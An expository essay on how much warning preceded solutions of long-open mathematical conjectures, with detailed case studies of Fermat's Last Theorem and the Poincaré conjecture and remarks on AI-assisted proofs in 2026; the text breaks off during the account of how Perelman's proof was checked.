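# Do long-open mathematical problems fall suddenly or after visible partial progress?

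## What counts as partial progress and as an abrupt solution

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that someone has proposed or believes but nobody has proved or refuted. Some stay open for a century or more. Fermat's Last Theorem was open for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers, was open from 1859 until 2026. Most people hear about such a proof as a single event. Mathematicians who worked on related problems may remember it as the last in a long run of theorems, though sometimes they were as surprised as everybody else.

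A mathematical problem is either open or solved, but progress towards a solution comes in degrees. Proving a conjecture about all whole numbers requires an argument that covers every one of them, while refuting it requires only one counterexample. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, said in a June 2025 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that a rule that holds 99.99% of the time is good enough for most purposes, and that mathematicians are among the few people who care about the remainder. A mathematician who cannot prove the whole conjecture may still prove a special case or a weaker bound, which is called a partial result.

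### Records, reductions, programmes and barriers

An invented problem makes the different kinds of progress easier to see. A row has n lanterns, each either lit or dark. A caretaker switches one lantern at a time, using a fixed rule that chooses the next lantern from the current pattern, and stops only when all are dark. The "lantern conjecture" is that the caretaker always stops, whatever the row's length and starting pattern.

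A record is a number that measures the best partial result so far. For example, a computer search might check every starting pattern for rows of up to 30 lanterns and find no exception, and a year later another search might reach 34. A mathematician might instead prove that in a row of any length the caretaker always gets down to 70 lit lanterns or fewer, and another might lower the 70 to 12. The row length and the bound are both records, but only the bound can reach a value that proves the conjecture, because a bound of 0 would be the conjecture itself.

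A reduction is a proof that the conjecture follows from some other statement. The lantern conjecture has an easy one. A row of n lanterns has only 2ⁿ patterns, so a caretaker who never meets the same pattern twice must eventually stop. The conjecture therefore follows from the claim that no pattern ever repeats. Proving this requires checking no new rows and improves neither record, but it changes the question that people work on.

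A programme is a published plan of attack whose missing steps are known. Suppose someone plans to rule out repeats by giving each pattern a number, its "energy", and then proving that a switch never raises the energy and that the energy cannot stay level for ever. Once the energy is defined and the first proof is finished, readers of the plan know that only the second proof remains. They don't know how hard it is, and it may contain the whole difficulty of the problem.

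A barrier is a proof or strong argument that a known method cannot settle the conjecture. On the podcast, Tao gave an example from the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Removing a well-chosen 0.01% or so of the primes would eliminate the twins, but the remaining list would still pass the usual statistical tests for primes. An argument that relied on those tests alone would therefore also "prove" that the edited list has twins, which is false. Any real proof has to use some delicate feature of the primes that the edited list lacks.

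Barriers are hard to score as partial progress. They improve no record, and learning of one should probably lower the estimated odds of an early proof by the method in question. But they keep mathematicians from wasting years on that method and show what kind of advance to watch for. In Nautilus' *In Mathematics, It Often Takes a Good Map to Find Answers*, James Maynard of Oxford says one obstacle to proving the twin prime conjecture is that mathematicians have no all-purpose way to distinguish numbers with an even number of prime factors from numbers with an odd number. He thinks anyone who found such a way would be well on the way to a proof.

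### Why a record can rise for ever

The Collatz conjecture concerns a simple rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 13, gives 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number leads to 1.

Barina (2025), in *Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture*, reported a check of every starting number up to 2⁷¹, about 2.4 × 10²¹. Barina's best program, which used graphics processors, ran 1,335 times as fast as the project's first program on an ordinary processor, and thousands of parallel workers shared the load. Angeltveit (2026), in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz conjecture*, then found a method that should reach 2⁷⁷, a range 64 times as large, with similar computing resources. Angeltveit also describes a proof as apparently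 out of reach with current techniques. Checking up to any limit leaves infinitely many numbers untested. The record mostly reflects computing power and clever programming, and it would keep rising even if no one ever had an idea about why the conjecture is true.

Checking many cases of a conjecture counts as evidence that it is true, but such evidence has misled people before. In 1919 George Pólya considered the statement that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. The first limit at which it fails is 906,150,257.

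The Mertens conjecture is a more extreme case. Each whole number scores 0 if the square of a prime divides it, and otherwise +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. M(x) is the sum of the scores from 1 to x. For x = 10 the scores are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 1, so M(10) = −1. Mertens conjectured in 1897 that M(x), ignoring its sign, never exceeds √x. Odlyzko and te Riele disproved this in 1985, yet M(x) stays within ±0.571√x for every x from 2 to 10¹⁶, according to *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025). Kim and Nguyen proved in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (2025) that the first counterexample is below exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a number with about 8.5 billion billion digits. Kotnik and van de Lune, who knew the conjecture was false, had earlier studied the peaks and troughs of M(x)/√x and estimated that the first counterexample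 was near exp(5.15 × 10²³), which is much too high.

Partial results that come with a proof can fall short in a similar way. Tao proved that, roughly speaking, 99% of Collatz starting numbers eventually drop far below where they began. The sequences at first rise and fall with a downward drift, like the money of a gambler playing at slightly unfavourable odds. Probability theory can show that almost every such gambler loses, but it cannot rule out one who keeps winning, and a single starting number whose sequence grows without bound would disprove the conjecture. Tao thought it might be feasible to prove that 99% of starting numbers reach 1, but that a proof for all of them "looks hard".

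### How partial results turn into a method

Records can improve indefinitely, and a theorem about 99% of cases may never extend to the rest. Tao argues that partial results are still worth pursuing because they are how mathematicians build methods. He explains this most fully in a list of 23 steps in his advice for students. Sotala's *Rationality advice from Terry Tao* summarises the accompanying warning to be suspicious when a major problem seems to solve itself, because the real process is usually far longer and more complicated.

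In Tao's list, someone first isolates a toy version of the big problem and solves it by some method, A. Method A fails on the full problem but extends to a few more special cases. People eventually see that A depends on a property, P, that all the solved cases happen to share. They hope that every case has P, until someone finds a family of cases without it. They turn to the simplest of these, and after A fails several times for lack of P, everyone stops trying to repair it. Then somebody notices that this case resembles a problem in another field, where specialists have succeeded with a different method, B. Adapting B takes great effort, and it too solves only part of the problem.

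This cycle repeats for years. Eventually mathematicians understand the strengths and weaknesses of a collection of methods, and the methods begin to merge. One family handles every case with a general property P\*, another handles every case with Q\*, and every known example has one or the other. That suggests a new conjecture, C, that every case does. Somebody checks that C implies the original problem, which is a major reduction, and the cycle starts again with C as the target. After perhaps several rounds, the problem comes down to one key conjecture, K. At step 21, a new method settles an important special case of K. At step 22, mathematicians use everything they have learned to extend that method until they can prove K, then C, then the original problem. At step 23, they apply the new tools to related problems.

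Toy versions of a problem let mathematicians work on its difficulties one at a time. If ten things make a problem hard, Tao told the Lex Fridman Podcast, a mathematician should switch off nine of them, solve what is left, do the same for each of the others, and only then start to combine them. Tao's work with Ben Green on arithmetic progressions, evenly spaced runs of numbers such as 5, 11, 17, 23, is an example of the combining stage. Green had a method for primes in progressions of length three. Tao had techniques for longer progressions, which reduced the problem to proving that a certain set related to the primes was random enough. Green replied that nobody could prove that much and offered a weaker property, which was too weak for Tao to use. They went back and forth until they found a property that Green could prove and Tao could use, and with it they proved that the primes contain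 progressions of every length.

Tao's list is a persuasive description of how much preparation a big proof usually needs. It fits Tao's remark to Patel, in the March 2026 interview *Terence Tao*, that in papers for the top journals existing methods tend to do about 80% of the job and a new technique does the rest. The list is weaker as a forecasting tool. It is a stylised story in advice to students, with no count of how many solutions followed this pattern, and it describes a problem that somebody solved. A problem that stays open for another two centuries may also go through the first nineteen steps, and at step 12 the two would look alike to the people working on them.

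### Warning time and abrupt solutions

Warning time is the number of years between the result that opened the successful route and the proof. It starts when someone connects the decisive method to the conjecture, which may be long after the method was invented. For example, many mathematicians believed that proving the Schinzel–Zassenhaus conjecture, a statement about polynomials, would require some new invention. According to Nautilus, Vesselin Dimitrov proved it with a novel combination of techniques that were more than 40 years old. Nobody had seen that these techniques belonged together, so the proof came with almost no warning.

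A solution is abrupt if informed observers had no reason, from the records or a published programme, to expect it soon. This depends on what people could have known at the time more than on how quickly the solution came. A proof that arrives two years after the opening result is not abrupt if everyone could see the one missing step, while a proof that arrives thirty years after it may well be, if the opening result looked like a curiosity for most of that time. Historians measure warning time afterwards, when it is clear which of many promising results mattered.

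That leaves three questions to ask about any solved conjecture. The first is what could be measured beforehand: whether there was a record, how it changed, and whether anyone had published a reduction or a programme. The second is whether the proof grew out of that visible work. If the energy argument had settled the lantern conjecture, the computer checks of rows of 30 and 34 lanterns would have contributed nothing to the proof, and an observer who followed that record would have missed the progress that mattered. The third is when an informed observer should have raised the odds. Someone who gave the lantern conjecture a 1% chance of being solved in any given year might reasonably have gone to 5% or 10% once the energy programme was in print with a single step missing. The answer also has to allow for other programmes that looked just as good at the time and failed.

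An informed observer here means someone who has read the published work on the problem but has no access to private drafts. A specialist knows which lemma is missing and who is working on it. A mathematician in another field has coarser clues. The biggest, according to Nautilus, is that many people have tried and failed, and another is whether the problem resembles one that has already been solved. The public mostly hears about the last step. Tao complained to the podcast that whoever takes that step gets too much attention, partly because the decades of work before it are hard to explain to non-experts. In *Does One Have to be a Genius to Do Maths?*, Tao (2007) cites Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem about three-dimensional shapes, as work that built on earlier foundations, though he allows that the advance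 from one stage to the next can be "rather unexpected". The same proof can therefore seem abrupt to a newspaper reader and mildly surprising to an algebraist, yet arrive roughly when a dozen specialists expected it.

Specialists also misjudge how close a problem is to being solved. After two months of work, Tao and four colleagues thought they had solved a hard problem about wave-like equations. They were planning to celebrate when one of them noticed that they had estimated only twelve of thirteen terms. The thirteenth was worse than the other twelve together, and a real proof took two years. Specialists make larger misjudgements about whole problems. In June 2025 Tao called the twin prime conjecture "somewhat close" and expected many better partial results on it within ten years. He had "no clue" about the Riemann hypothesis, for which no approach seemed even remotely viable. In November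 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

People who forecast AI want to know whether AI systems' ability to do research, including research on AI itself, will follow its measured trends or suddenly leap ahead of them. Solved conjectures are one place to check how much warning came before hard research problems were solved in the past. The warning may also be getting shorter. Tao told Patel that human mathematicians advance in small stages and mark their way as they go, whereas the AI tools of early 2026 "either succeed or they fail" and were very bad at producing partial progress.

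## Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 2 it has infinitely many, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Pierre de Fermat, a French lawyer, wrote the claim in the margin of a book in the late 1630s and added that he had a marvellous proof that was too long to fit there. Nobody has found that proof, and many experts doubt that it existed.

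For most of the next 350 years, people tried to prove the conjecture one exponent at a time. The proof came from the theory of elliptic curves, which nobody connected closely with Fermat's equation until the 1980s.

### The record of exponents

A solution for n = 15 would give a solution for n = 5, because x¹⁵ = (x³)⁵. A proof for exponent 5 therefore covers every multiple of 5. Every whole number above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so only 4 and the odd primes need a proof.

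Fermat left a proof for exponent 4. It uses "infinite descent", in which any solution would lead to a smaller one, and positive whole numbers cannot shrink for ever. Euler dealt with exponent 3 in the eighteenth century. *Introduction to Fermat's Last Theorem* (Cox, 1993) dates Dirichlet and Legendre's proof for 5 to 1825. Dirichlet then tried 7, failed, and published a proof for the easier exponent 14 in 1832. Lamé proved 7 in 1839.

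Ernst Kummer found the first method that covered many exponents at once. Using complex numbers whose pth power is 1, he could split zᵖ − yᵖ into p factors. If numbers in this larger system broke into primes in only one way, as ordinary whole numbers do, the factors would be so constrained that no solution could exist. Kummer discovered in 1844 that this unique factorisation fails at p = 23. He then defined a "class number" for each prime p that measures how badly it fails, and in 1847 he proved Fermat's claim for every prime that does not divide its class number, now called a regular prime. The only irregular primes below 100 are 37, 59 and 67. By 1857 Kummer had dealt with these using further criteria, though his work had gaps that Vandiver filled in the 1920s. According to Cox, Kummer was mainly interested in another problem, the reciprocity laws, so this advance on Fermat was partly a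 by-product.

Kummer's test for regularity involves only a sequence of fractions, the Bernoulli numbers, which made it suitable for computers. In *The irregular primes to 125000* (1978), Wagstaff reported that the theorem held for all exponents up to 125,000. Buhler, Crandall and Sompolski reached a million in *Irregular primes to one million* (1992), and Buhler, Crandall and colleagues (1993), in *Irregular primes and cyclotomic invariants to four million*, took the record to four million. Since each proved exponent also covers its multiples, a little arithmetic gives the share of all exponents settled at each stage:

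| Date | Exponents proved | Share of all exponents settled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1600s | 4 | 25% |
| 1700s | 3 and 4 | 50% |
| 1825 | 5 added | 60% |
| 1839 | 7 added | 66% |
| 1857 | all primes below 100 | 82% |
| 1978 | all primes below 125,000 | 92.8% |
| 1992 | all primes below 1,000,000 | 93.9% |
| 1993 | all primes below 4,000,000 | 94.5% |

Between 1978 and 1993, the range of exponents checked grew 32-fold, but the share of all exponents for which the theorem was known to hold rose by less than two percentage points. Proving it for a finite list of primes could never bring that share to 100%.

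Gerd Faltings's work of 1983 did better by that measure. He proved a general conjecture of Mordell's which implies that, for each exponent from 4 up, Fermat's equation has at most finitely many solutions without a common factor. In 1985 Granville and Heath-Brown used this to show that the theorem holds for almost all exponents. For any prime p of at least 5, a solution with exponent kp is also a solution with exponent p, made of kth powers. Since there are only finitely many solutions for p, k cannot be very large, so the theorem holds for all large enough multiples of p. As more primes are included, the proportion of exponents divisible by at least one of them approaches 100%, and so does the proportion for which the theorem holds.

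This still left the conjecture wide open. Only prime exponents mattered, and primes make up 0% of the whole numbers in the same limiting sense, so the 1985 result was compatible with a counterexample at every prime above the computers' limit.

Professionals had mostly stopped working on the problem. Wiles had dreamed of solving it since he was ten. He told NOVA's *The Proof* (1997) that the only techniques available were 130 years old and did not seem to get to the root of the problem. His doctoral supervisor at Cambridge, John Coates, steered him towards elliptic curves instead.

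### From a solution to an impossible curve

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x(x + 9)(x − 16), where the right-hand side is a cubic with three different roots. For any prime q, one can count the solutions modulo q, treating two numbers as equal if they differ by a multiple of q. One expects about q solutions. This curve has 7 solutions modulo 7, a shortfall of 0, and 15 modulo 11, a shortfall of −4.

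A modular form is a function of a complex number with an extraordinary amount of symmetry. Many of them can be written as power series, and one example is the series that begins

t − t² − t³ − t⁴ + t⁵ + t⁶ + 3t⁸ + t⁹ − t¹⁰ − 4t¹¹ …

The coefficient of t⁷ is 0 and the coefficient of t¹¹ is −4, the same as the two shortfalls. The match continues at every larger prime. An elliptic curve is modular if some modular form matches it in this way. Each form has a level, a whole number that describes its symmetries, and the level here is 15. *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures*, by Rubin and Silverberg, uses this curve as an example and traces the general conjecture to problems that Yutaka Taniyama posed in 1955. In the early 1960s Goro Shimura gave the conjecture its present form, which is that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. It became widely known only in 1967, when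 André Weil published it as an exercise for the interested reader.

Yves Hellegouarch began attaching elliptic curves to Fermat's equation in the late 1960s, but he used known facts about the equation to learn about the curves. In 1985 Gerhard Frey proposed using the curves to study the equation, arguing that a solution would produce a curve that could not be modular. His proof had serious gaps, and Jean-Pierre Serre identified a precise conjecture that would fill them. Ken Ribet proved Serre's conjecture in the summer of 1986, after Barry Mazur pointed out that Ribet's existing argument needed only a small addition.

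1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, where p is a prime of at least 5 and a, b and c have no common factor. One of the three must be even, and rearranging the equation makes it b.
2. Write down Frey's curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). The roots of the cubic are 0, aᵖ and −bᵖ, so the gaps between them are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ, which equals cᵖ. The discriminant, which is the product of the squares of these gaps, is (abc)²ᵖ. It is a perfect pth power, which would be a remarkable coincidence for an ordinary curve.
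3. Suppose this curve is modular. The matching form then has a level equal to the product of the different primes that divide abc.
4. Now keep only the remainders of the coefficients on division by p. Every odd prime in the level divides the discriminant a number of times that is a multiple of p. Ribet proved that in this situation the prime can go: some other modular form, with that prime missing from its level, has coefficients with the same remainders. (An earlier theorem of Mazur's supplies a condition that this step needs.) Repeating the step removes every odd prime and leaves level 2.
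5. There are no forms of the required kind at level 2. Mathematicians already knew this, and it is easy to check. Frey's curve therefore cannot be modular.

So if every elliptic curve is modular, no solution can exist. This is a reduction in the sense used earlier, and it works for all prime exponents from 5 upwards at once. It requires the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture only for semistable curves, a well-behaved class that includes Frey's curve.

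The exponent record plays no part in this argument. Rubin and Silverberg assume that the exponent is a prime greater than three, and mention only in parentheses that it could be taken as greater than four million. The argument needs only the proofs for 3 and 4 from the older work. A later version, which Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote in August 2026, used slightly more. It is a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Kevin Buzzard, who runs a separate project to formalise the theorem, explained on Xena, in *FLT* (2026), that its treatment of Mazur's theorem covers only primes from 17 upwards. For smaller exponents it uses Kummer's proof for regular primes, which other mathematicians had already formalised. It does not use the computer searches.

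The four-million paper appeared in July 1993, a month after Wiles announced his proof. The computation has since continued for other reasons, and *Irregular primes to two billion* (2017) used it to test a separate conjecture about class groups.

### Wiles's proof and its repair

Wiles began work on modularity as soon as he heard of Ribet's theorem from a friend, and he told almost nobody. In *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem* (1995), he describes his plan to match a curve to a modular form by comparing remainders, first after division by one small prime and then after division by its powers.

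Wiles spent several months trying this with the prime 2 before he saw that 3 was better. A theorem of Langlands and Tunnell implied that, under a mild condition, the remainders of a curve's numbers modulo 3 agree with those of some modular form. He then had to extend this match to remainders modulo 9, 27 and so on, until it was exact. At each stage the pattern of remainders could continue in several ways, and he needed to rule out any extension that satisfied the natural conditions but came from no modular form. This amounted to showing that two infinite families were the same size.

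The turning point came in the spring of 1991, when Wiles found an algebraic criterion that reduced the comparison to two numerical quantities. The problem now resembled the class-number calculations of older number theory, but he could not finish the calculation with Iwasawa theory, which he had worked on as a student. Late that summer Coates told him about a new paper by Matthias Flach that extended ideas of Victor Kolyvagin. Flach's method seemed well suited to the problem, and Wiles switched to it.

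In January 1993 Wiles confided in a Princeton colleague, Nick Katz. To check the argument, they announced a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves". Wiles never told the students what the calculations were for, so they dropped out until only Katz was left. The argument still did not cover some curves, because they did not meet its condition at 3. In May, Wiles realised that for each of these curves he could find a second curve that had the same remainders modulo 5 and did meet the condition at 3. The main argument showed that the second curve was modular, so the first curve's remainders modulo 5 were modular too, and he could work up through the powers of 5 instead of the powers of 3.

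On 23 June 1993, at the end of three lectures in Cambridge, Wiles wrote Fermat's Last Theorem on the blackboard and said he had proved it. Katz then spent July and August checking the manuscript line by line, and one of his questions exposed a gap. The method of Flach and Kolyvagin did not give the exact upper bound that the class-number step required. Wiles publicly acknowledged the problem in early December.

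Rubin and Silverberg pointed out that one of Wiles's main results did not depend on the faulty calculation and gave the first infinite collection of essentially different modular elliptic curves. If the repair had failed, mathematicians would still have had a large partial result on modularity, but no proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Wiles worked on the gap alone through the autumn and was joined at the beginning of 1994 by his former student Richard Taylor. After three months they had tried every modification they could think of. On 19 September 1994 Wiles went back to the failed method, mainly to understand why it could not work, and saw that the obstacle was what he needed to complete the Iwasawa-theory approach he had abandoned three years earlier. The proof appeared in 1995, in a paper by Wiles and a companion paper by Taylor and Wiles. By 2001 Taylor and three others had extended the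 method to all elliptic curves.

### Was Ribet's theorem a warning?

By the definition given earlier, the warning time was eight years, from Ribet's theorem to the repaired proof. Hardly anyone took the theorem as a warning. Coates, one of the leading experts on elliptic curves, told NOVA that he had not thought the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture was "accessible to proof at present" and had not expected to see a proof in his lifetime. Ribet placed himself among the vast majority who thought it "completely inaccessible", and did not try to prove it. According to Miles Reid's *Eulogy for Andrew Wiles*, the received wisdom from the 1970s was that the conjecture was probably true but "unlikely ever to be proved". A popular account written for the Abel Prize, which Wiles won in 2016, gives the pessimistic reading of 1986, that perhaps the link meant both problems were impossible.

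These recollections date from after the proof and may exaggerate the pessimism, since the story is better if everyone had given up. But the state of the modularity problem in 1986 supports them. The conjecture was about thirty years old, and Wiles notes in his paper that people had checked it numerically in many cases, but before his work they knew only finitely many j-invariants to be modular. A j-invariant is a number that labels a curve's shape, and there are infinitely many. Wiles did not fear competition in the first years because he thought nobody, including him, had "any real idea how to do it".

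Cox describes two routes other than modularity from the late 1980s, each of which would have proved Fermat's claim for all sufficiently large exponents from a standard conjecture. One depended on an inequality that Yoichi Miyaoka announced as a theorem in Bonn in 1988. The press celebrated, and about a week later he withdrew the proof because of an error. An observer that spring could reasonably have thought Miyaoka's route was closer to success than Ribet's. The other route relied on a conjecture of Vojta's that was still open when Wiles gave his lectures.

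There is still a case for thinking that a proof became more likely in 1986. Fermat's equation had been an isolated curiosity, and Wiles told Plus, in *Very old problem turns 30*, that as a professional he had thought it a poor problem to work on because it probably wouldn't generate any results. Ribet's theorem tied it to a conjecture at the centre of number theory, on which even a failed attempt would probably produce useful mathematics. Mazur was also developing a theory of how patterns of remainders extend, Haruzo Hida had built families of examples, and the Langlands–Tunnell theorem was already in print. Nobody had published a plan connecting these tools to modularity, so they did not amount to a programme, but they were more than Fermat's Last Theorem had ever had.

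So Ribet's theorem should have raised the odds of a proof within ten years only modestly, perhaps from almost nothing to a few per cent. It showed where a proof could come from but gave little idea of when. Nearly all specialists found the 1993 announcement abrupt, and Wiles's secrecy made it more so. By the spring of 1991 he had reduced the problem to a single calculation. If he had published that, experts would have had two years to see a proof approaching. Instead, Katz had five months' notice, and most of the audience in Cambridge had a few days of rumours.

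## The Poincaré conjecture

Grigori Perelman, a geometer at the Steklov Institute in St Petersburg, proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003 by completing a programme that had been published twenty years earlier. His proof still came as a surprise. Wiles had no published programme to follow when he set out to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

The conjecture is about a test for recognising spheres. A rubber band around a ball can slide over the surface and shrink to a point. On a doughnut, a band that passes through the hole can't. The sphere is the only finite surface without an edge on which every loop can shrink to a point. In 1904 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether the test also works one dimension up. A three-dimensional manifold is a space that looks like ordinary space near every point, much as the Earth's surface looks flat to someone standing on it. The 3-sphere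 is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin in four-dimensional space. The conjecture is that every finite three-dimensional manifold without an edge, in which every loop can shrink to a point, is a 3-sphere, possibly stretched or dented.

The conjecture looks easy, but good mathematicians made mistakes about it from the start. John Milnor's *The Poincaré Conjecture* (2000), the official description for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, begins with these mistakes. In 1900 Poincaré claimed that a cruder test was enough to identify a sphere. He disproved this four years later with a manifold whose points are the possible positions of an icosahedron inside a sphere. In 1934 Henry Whitehead offered a proof, then found a counterexample to a theorem he had claimed in it. Many other false proofs followed, some with errors that were hard to detect.

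### Three dimensions last

Mathematicians also asked the question about higher-dimensional spheres, using a slightly stronger test because loops cannot detect every kind of hole. Stephen Smale announced a proof for dimensions 5 and above in 1960 and published it in 1961. John Stallings soon found a different proof for dimensions 7 and above, which Christopher Zeeman extended to dimensions 5 and 6.

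The conjecture is easier to prove in higher dimensions because there is more room. A loop sweeps out a disc as it shrinks, and the proofs need discs that do not cross themselves or each other. Two flat sheets usually cross along a line in three dimensions and at a point in four, so the discs can obstruct each other. In five or more dimensions, a small shift separates the sheets. Smale could therefore build a manifold from simple pieces called handles and cancel handles against each other until only two balls remained, glued along their boundaries.

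Michael Freedman proved the four-dimensional case in 1982, using constructions too crumpled for calculus to describe. That left open whether a smooth four-dimensional manifold that passes the test must match the sphere smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that OpenAI disproved this smooth version in six papers dated 4 December 2026, and that the proof checker Lean accepted the central theorem. OpenAI found two routes to the result. The one that Lean has checked uses objects called monopoles, and the other follows a programme that Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, describes having helped to develop. In dimension 3 the smooth and crumpled versions of the question are equivalent.

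Only dimensions three and four remained unsolved after 1961, and only dimension three after 1982. This did not show that a proof for dimension three was any closer, because Smale's argument needed room that three dimensions do not have.

### Geometrization and the Ricci flow

In 1982 William Thurston proposed what became known as the geometrization conjecture. Any surface can be given a uniform geometry that is round, flat or saddle-shaped everywhere. Thurston conjectured that any compact three-dimensional manifold can be cut along spheres and tori (doughnut surfaces) into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. The Poincaré conjecture would follow as a special case, so Thurston had reduced it to a much larger problem. He proved his conjecture for manifolds that contain a certain kind of surface with loops that cannot shrink to a point. A manifold in which every loop shrinks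 to a point contains no such surface, so his proof did not cover the Poincaré conjecture.

Richard Hamilton, then at Cornell, published a different approach in the same year. A metric, g, is a rule for measuring distances at each point of a manifold. Ricci curvature, Ric, measures how strongly space curves, on average, around each direction. Hamilton let the metric change with time according to

∂g/∂t = −2 Ric.

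Distances shrink in directions of positive curvature and grow in directions of negative curvature. The equation resembles the heat equation, which describes how the temperature in a metal rod evens out, and Hamilton hoped that curvature would even out in the same way. A round 3-sphere stays round, and its radius r follows r² = r₀² − 4t, so a sphere that starts with radius 10 vanishes at time 25.

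Hamilton proved that if the Ricci curvature is positive everywhere at the start, the manifold becomes rounder as it shrinks. His main estimate shows that wherever the curvature becomes large, it also becomes nearly equal in all directions. The Poincaré conjecture would therefore follow if every manifold that passed the loop test could be given a metric with positive Ricci curvature. Nobody knew how to show that directly, so a proof using the flow had to work for any starting shape.

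The difficulty appears in a dumbbell shape, where two large round ends of radius 10 are joined by a long neck whose cross-section is an ordinary sphere of radius 1. The neck's radius roughly follows r² = 1 − 2t, so it pinches off at about t = ½, when the ends have hardly shrunk. The curvature becomes infinite there, which mathematicians call a singularity, and the flow cannot continue. Hamilton's remedy was surgery, which means stopping just before the pinch, cutting the neck, capping both holes and restarting the flow on each piece.

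### What was missing in 1998

Cao and Chow (1998) described Hamilton's programme in *Recent Developments on the Ricci Flow*, four years before Perelman's first paper. Hamilton wanted to understand singularities well enough to perform surgery before each one, and then to show that any flow that runs for ever breaks the manifold into Thurston's pieces. He had recently proved the second step for flows whose curvature stays bounded after rescaling.

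To study singularities, Hamilton magnified the manifold near the point where the curvature was blowing up, and slowed down time to match. He proved that he could always choose the magnifications so that the limit was, up to symmetry, a round sphere, a cylinder with spherical cross-sections, or the product of a line and a "cigar". If the limit is a round sphere, the manifold can be identified, and if it is a cylinder, there is a neck to cut in surgery. The cigar is a surface that is rounded at one end and approaches a tube of fixed width at the other, and its product with a line has no spherical neck to cut.

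Hamilton conjectured that the cigar never occurs. Far from its tip, the cigar is a nearly flat tube with a short loop around it. Hamilton's Little Loop Lemma ruled out short loops in large, nearly flat regions, but only for manifolds without negative curvature. The magnified limits have no negative curvature, but the manifold just before the limit may have a little. Cao and Chow explained that the lemma would extend to this case if a Harnack-type inequality, which compares curvature at different places and times, held for any starting metric. They called the proof of this inequality "a crucial step". So both the programme and this missing step were in print. Surgery in three dimensions also had to be worked out, including a proof that the cuts could not accumulate at ever shorter intervals.

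### Perelman's three papers

Perelman posted the first paper online in November 2002. Perelman (2002), in *The entropy formula for the Ricci flow and its geometric applications*, ruled out the cigar without proving the inequality that Hamilton had wanted. He used a new quantity, which in three dimensions is

W = ∫ [τ(R + |∇f|²) + f − 3] (4πτ)^(−3/2) e^(−f) dV.

Here R is the total curvature at a point, and τ sets the scale at which one examines the manifold. The function f spreads a total weight of 1 over the manifold, with more weight where f is lower. As the metric follows the Ricci flow, τ decreases and f changes by a matching equation. Perelman showed that the rate of change of W is then the integral of a square, so W never decreases. He called the result an entropy formula by analogy with physics, where entropy never decreases in an isolated system.

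The no-local-collapsing theorem follows from it. Suppose that a region of radius r has curvature of at most 1/r², so that it is fairly flat at its own scale. The theorem guarantees it a volume of at least κr³, where κ depends only on the starting metric and on how long the flow has run. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the theorem fails, so that as a singularity approaches there are regions whose volume is a smaller and smaller fraction of r³.
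2. Put nearly all the weight in such a region. To fit a total weight of 1 into so little volume, f has to be very negative there, and W at scale τ = r² falls without limit.
3. If the region appears at time t, then τ has fallen by t since the start, so at time zero it was t + r². W cannot decrease as time runs forwards, so at time zero, at that larger scale, it must have been at least as low.
4. The starting metric is smooth and these scales stay bounded, so W has a lowest possible value at time zero. This is a contradiction.

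Far from its tip, the cigar times a line looks like flat space rolled up in one direction, with circumference 2π. A large ball of radius r there has a volume of about 2π × πr², or roughly 20r². Dividing by r³ gives 20/r, which falls below any κ for large enough r, so the cigar fails. Perelman wrote that the theorem removed "the major stumbling block in Hamilton's approach to geometrization". Hamilton told the London Mathematical Society in 2006 that Perelman had shown "it was close, but no cigar!", according to a report in MacTutor's *The Ricci Flow and the Poincaré Conjecture*.

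In his second paper, *Ricci flow with surgery on three-manifolds* (March 2003), Perelman found an unjustified statement in Hamilton's published surgery argument that he could not repair, so he took a different approach. He cut necks of a very small radius h, far below a second radius r. At scales below r, every highly curved region has one of a few standard shapes. The difficulty was to make h as small as he liked without r falling to zero. He also withdrew a claim from his first paper that had turned out to be unjustified, though his other conclusions did not depend on it.

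Perelman's third paper, *Finite extinction time for the solutions to the Ricci flow* (July 2003), gave a shortcut to the Poincaré conjecture that avoids studying the flow's long-run behaviour. Perelman covered the manifold with a family of loops and stretched a disc of least area across each one. A is the largest of these areas, for the family that makes it as small as possible. He proved that A changes at a rate of at most −2π − ½R_min A, where R_min is the lowest curvature on the manifold. Since R_min is at least −3/(2(t + c)) for some constant c, the ratio A/(t + c) falls at a rate of at least 2π/(t + c). If the flow continued forever, A would eventually become negative, which is impossible for an area, so every piece must vanish in finite time. Undoing the surgeries then shows that the original manifold was a set of spheres joined together, which is a sphere.

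### How mathematicians checked the proof

The three papers came to fewer than 70 pages and left out many details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott put their first notes on the papers online in June 2003 (Bessières, Besson and colleagues, *Geometrisation of 3-manifolds*, 2010). That month Milnor (2003), in *Towards the Poincaré Conjecture and the Classification of 3-Manifolds*, wrote only that the conjecture "may possibly have been proved". When he revised the prize description a year later, he noted that full details had still not appeared.

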